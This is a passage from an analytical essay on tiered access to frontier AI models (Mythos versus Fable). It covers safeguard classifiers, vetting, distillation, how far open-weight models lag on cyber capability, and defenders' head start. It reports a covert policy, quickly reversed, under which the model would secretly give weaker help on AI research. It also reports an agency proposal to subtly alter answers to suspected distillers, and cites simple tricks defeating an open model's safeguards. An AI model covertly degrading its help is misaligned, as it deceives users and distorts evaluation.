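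An average over all tasks, or all sessions, says little about the people whom the safeguards affect most. Suppose that 40 customers in every 1,000 work in computer security or biology, that everyone uses Fable equally often, and that the classifiers flag every session from those 40 customers and none from the other 960. The average is then 4%, which fits Anthropic's figure of under 5%. Yet 960 customers have the full model, and the other 40 have paid for Fable and get Opus. (These numbers are constructed, and real use is less tidy.)

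For security and protein design, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores for Mythos but none for Fable. The closest comparison is with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested with its safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cyberattack scenarios) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Binder design (making proteins that attach to a target) | 85.1% | 82.6% |

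These gaps of roughly nine, eight and three points probably understate the loss. Most Claude applications send Fable's flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, and Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 at launch with flagged requests blocked instead of passed to another model, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive security tasks.

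### Where versioning fits and where it fails

Fable looks like a damaged good, similar to IBM's slow printer. Anthropic has one product and spends extra to make the lower version by taking something away. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, and it has to run the classifiers alongside the model.

Versioning works only if the versions have different prices. If the seller in Varian's example charged $30 for both the fast version and the slow one, nobody would choose the slow one. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, both at standard speed and in fast mode, and the two share one usage limit on the Max and Ultra plans. At equal prices, a security team has good reason to prefer Mythos, and only Anthropic's checks keep the team from choosing it.

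The price history also doesn't fit a premium product. Anthropic has cut the output price of its restricted models from $125 to $50 and then to $40, and it gave away much of the early use. A penetration tester pays the same price as a web designer, even if the tester would gladly pay twice as much.

Vetting can still favour customers with money. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access needs, among other things, a recognised security certificate, a suitable annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can cite their legal security obligations instead. Every applicant for that tier must also have background checks and company-controlled devices. A large bank already has all of this. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, so a company that wants Mythos to scan its code has a reason to buy one. Customers who get Mythos through a cloud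 provider may receive a private offer, whose terms outsiders cannot compare with the list price.

Yet several of the rules make little sense as a way of finding rich customers. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, and it can pay by the token. Drug companies are among the best customers for research tools, and a seller sorting buyers by willingness to pay would have let them in first, but for most of the summer they could not buy access to Fable's full biology skills. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a rule that it says lost it goodwill.

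The stated reason for the two versions is that these skills could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, which explains why the versions have the same price and why access to one is restricted. A commercial motive explains some of the paperwork and perhaps why Claude Security is part of the Enterprise plan. On this evidence, safety seems to be the main reason for having two versions, though there is also some commercial benefit.

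Some self-selection remains, because applicants choose which tier to apply for. The higher tiers allow more but require stricter security, cap the number of users and take longer to join. A team that only investigates incidents would gain little from Red Team Access and has good reason to choose the lower tier. The evidence requirement works somewhat like the Saturday-night rule on air tickets, because a real testing firm can easily produce certificates and old reports and a criminal cannot. Unlike the airline, however, the provider has to review each applicant's documents.

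### Complaints about the restricted version

The most common complaint is that the classifiers block legitimate work, which Anthropic concedes and has tried to fix by narrowing them. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable hands over by about 85%, mostly by letting through questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. With Fable 5.1 it began to let ordinary users search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them, and it expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool. These changes help patients, students and programmers much more than virologists, whose legitimate requests are hard to tell from dangerous ones. Growing a pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and it may be impossible to tell which from the request alone. This is the best argument for vetting people as well as requests.

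Vetting creates unequal access. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over foreign partners. A hospital in Lisbon needs to protect its records as much as one in Boston does. Anthropic has responded by widening access in steps and by putting Mythos inside security products that don't require vetting of the final user. Through such a product, the Lisbon hospital may get a list of repairs, but it cannot put its own questions to the model. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

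A third dispute began within hours of Fable 5's release. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its testing and safety, that Fable would give weaker help to people developing frontier AI models without telling them. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic would reduce Fable's own effectiveness, for instance by modifying the prompt, instead of handing the request to Opus. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all that traffic came from those organisations and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would affect more than 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers, so the true share was probably lower, but it was surely far above 0.03%.

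The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else, which would still advance the frontier and make power less equal. He proposed instead that the leading company stop using its top model for frontier research and that everyone else have access to it (Fortune, 2026).

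Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. That argument has some merit here, because Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the hidden limits helped enforce the ban. But holding back a rival is a different commercial motive from versioning, in which the seller wants every customer to buy something.

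Hidden limits also distort measurement. An outside group testing Fable on AI research would have scored the weakened model and mistaken the result for Fable's real ability. The day after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy, apologised, and began openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8, giving a reason when they came through the API. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Testers can now see which answers are not Fable's, but they still cannot measure the full model on those tasks. Even open safeguards affect scores. On one test of computer use, Fable 5.1 got zero for each task on which they intervened. US government testers are better placed, since Anthropic has promised them early access to important new models as well as to the safeguards.

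Research on ordinary products helps to explain the anger. *Consumer Response to Versioning* (Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan, 2012) reports six studies of how people judge a lower model that a company makes by removing or degrading features of a better one. People could see this practice as unfair and unethical, which made them less willing to buy from the brand. The effect depended on a sense that the company had broken a norm, and on how similar the degraded version seemed to the full one. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, so the studies would predict resentment. Safety may soften it by giving buyers a reason for the degradation other than profit. Fable's open restrictions on biology and security drew milder complaints in June than the hidden restriction that caused the uproar. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, said the open safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

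## Distillation, open-weight models and the spread of restricted capabilities

Anthropic can decide who gets Mythos because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this arrangement, in which people use a model through a controlled service and never hold its weights, the file of trained parameters. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

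### What a developer keeps by serving a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules, set quotas, offer different capabilities to different users, and withdraw any capability that turns out to be dangerous. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

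Releasing only part of a model doesn't reliably prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no amount of released information allows only good uses of a model.

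Controls on use need further controls that stop users from altering the model or building their own copy. Anthropic's vetting for Mythos would achieve little if a rejected applicant could get a copy elsewhere.

Later proposals add that defenders should get access to dangerous capabilities before attackers do. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" in 2025 define it in Lawfare as a strategy to shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards defenders. Under this strategy, fewer people should have access to more dangerous capabilities, but some defenders always should. Anthropic first gave access to a small group of defenders, while OpenAI argues for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. The researchers argue that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where organisations most need them.

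Structured access and differential access, like versioning, work only if nothing else is a good substitute for the top version. A seller can charge $90 for a fast version only if the $30 version is a poor substitute. Likewise, restricting Mythos works only if attackers can't get the same capabilities from Fable or another company's model.

The condition is stricter for security than for sales. A rival product that is 80% as good takes only part of a seller's profit. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough to break into a particular hospital, and the existence of a better model doesn't protect that hospital.

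### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many problems, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. Each answer a developer collects this way is itself an information good, because the developer pays for it once and can train any number of models on it.

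Distillation transfers selected skills rather than a whole model, and the training still takes a lot of computing. It also copies only the version that the copier can access. Someone distilling Fable gets the full model's answers on ordinary programming but Opus's answers on cyberattacks. However, a distilled model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at hacking, and its developer can release it without Fable's classifiers.

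Anthropic included distillation among the risks that Fable's classifiers screen for, so that someone copying Fable would learn from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. A single request is hard to judge because a copier and a paying customer may send the same programming problem. Patterns of use are more informative, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

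The agencies also allege that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, the data got past Anthropic's safeguard within weeks. Fable was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected Moonshot to release K3's weights at the end of July. Fable would have been on sale for only about five weeks by then, so its answers probably influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

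Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and connect it to the models R1 and V3. But their list of distilled models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The mistake doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but it makes the list poor evidence of how much distillation contributed to any one model.

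Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry responded in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the developers can do.

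The agencies recommend that US companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. Anthropic, by contrast, tells users when Opus has replaced Fable. Hidden changes would hurt a copier more than disclosed ones, because the copier would unknowingly train on bad answers. But like the hidden limits on AI research that Anthropic dropped in June, they would also hurt customers flagged by mistake.

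The agencies also describe a grey market in which middlemen resell access to US models, so the person a company has checked may not be the one using the model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Rivals can also catch up through their own research. Researchers usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that scores about the same on tests.

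The newest estimate for hacking skills is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI. It places models on a single index of cyber capability. The top open-weight model on the index is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had the model attack simulated networks, including one where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2.

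Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many tests into one index. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* instead compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
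| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models look worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't train on or tune for, so the public results probably overstate their capabilities. The trend is also unclear. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months this summer. Barry's later figure is at the top of that newer range, but it comes from different tests.

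The lag in months between closed and open-weight models is an unreliable basis for forecasts when progress comes in jumps. In April, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

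GLM-5.3 may already have done so. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Barry's estimate of six or seven months fits this account only loosely. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, which is earlier than Mythos Preview. Counting back from Barry's article in October gives March or April, which is about right. GLM-5.3 probably has the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview, perhaps at a lower level.

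If it does, distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Z.AI is unlikely to have copied it at scale. The company could have learned from GPT-5.5, though, and the US agencies say it took billions of tokens from that model.

### Delay as a version

A publisher that sells a hardback first and a paperback later uses delay to make two versions of one book. The prices of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Fable, look similar. The last column is based on the same request as before, with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

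| Model | Date in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 | $3.75 |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 | $1.20 |

The price fell by 68% in seven months. Lower running costs, competition and the move to a mass market seem to explain this better than a plan to charge impatient customers more, as publishers do with hardbacks. Any impatient reader can buy the hardback, whereas most companies could not have bought Mythos Preview in April at any price. Publishers also lose nothing from their keenest readers by cutting the price later, because those readers have already bought the book. Anthropic's keenest customers need more tokens every month, so a price cut reduces its revenue from them too.

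Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates how fast AI prices fall in general. The study draws on the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026, records of 3,237 models from Epoch AI, and 62 prices that Du collected by hand for notable models since 2020. Du sorts the models by input price and fits a curve of steady percentage decline to each tier:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), where the price halves every (ln 2)/λ years

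| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Prices in the sample | Time for the price to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The curve explains almost nothing about flagship prices. Du attributes this to a premium on models that reason at length before answering, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. The ratios for the four quarters in that average were 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The 0.5 comes from DeepSeek's R1, which cost $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the premium reflects market power rather than cost, but R1 is a different model and may be cheaper to run.

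Sorting models by price causes a bigger problem. A model whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier, so the tier can never include a price below $5. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, citing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the start of the mid-tier decline. The study is stronger evidence that older abilities become cheap than it is of how the newest ones are priced. GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, and by 2025 Google sold a much better model for $0.10.

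All three Mythos-class prices are in Du's flagship tier. They halved about every four months, far faster than Du's halving time of 3.59 years, though three prices from one company are an even smaller sample than Du's twelve.

### How long the head start lasts

For safety, the useful part of a delay is the time when defenders have a skill and attackers don't. It ends when the developer releases the skill to everyone or when an equivalent appears elsewhere, whichever happens sooner:

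head start = the smaller of (months of restriction, months until an equivalent arrives)

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to restrict a model for twelve months, but a rival matches it after seven. The head start is then seven months. Extending the restriction to eighteen months would not lengthen it, but cutting the restriction to five months would shorten it to five.

The developer has to plan without knowing when the rival will arrive. Suppose the rival is equally likely to need four months or ten, and the restriction lasts eight. The head start is then either four months or eight, an average of six. Planning around the rival's average arrival time would give an estimate of seven, which is too high because an early arrival shortens the head start in full, while a late one can't extend it past the end of the restriction.

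An equivalent model ends the defenders' head start only if attackers can use it. GPT-5.5 made its jump in capability in the same month as Mythos Preview, but it is a closed model, so OpenAI could still control its use. Fable 5 didn't end the head start either, provided its safeguards held. By this measure, the head start from Mythos Preview lasted a little over four months, from 7 April until GLM-5.3 arrived in August. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks of it to the June shutdown.

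Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but a fix protects people only after they install it. If vetting takes one month of the seven-month head start, and writing and distributing a fix takes four, defenders must find a flaw by the end of the third month to fix it before the head start ends. That leaves them two months to search.

Published fixes can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Shipping the fixes sooner would have closed that gap, but restricting Mythos for longer would not have.

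The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than restricting the best models. The two strategies overlap, because Anthropic's partners use the restricted model to find flaws. But their head start may be brief, and its value depends on how quickly flaws are patched. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China will match the new models' cyber skills in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

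### The case for wide release

In the constructed example, the rival's model is available from the seventh month, but the developer restricts its own until the twelfth. During those five months, attackers can use an equivalent model while honest users are still waiting for the developer's. The restriction still does some good if the developer's model is clearly better or cheaper, but otherwise it mostly sends customers to the rival.

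Those customers can switch to open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and call this an exciting time to be buying tokens. This competition gives Anthropic a reason to release models sooner and fight distillation harder. Fighting distillation serves both safety and profit, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is for safety.

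Open-weight models have advantages that a restricted service can't match. AISI points out that users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw them, as happened to Fable's users in June. They are also cheap. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

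The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer. Delangue's argument is stronger for organisations with skilled staff, such as Hugging Face, than for hospitals, which may not have anyone to run the model.

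Another argument for wide release is that structured access concentrates power in companies with products to sell. Shevlane accepts the concern but doubts that open release would solve it, because people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say over how others use it. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the terms of access. The US government's part in reviewing applications for Mythos is a step in that direction, though it gives no say to hospitals and companies in other countries.
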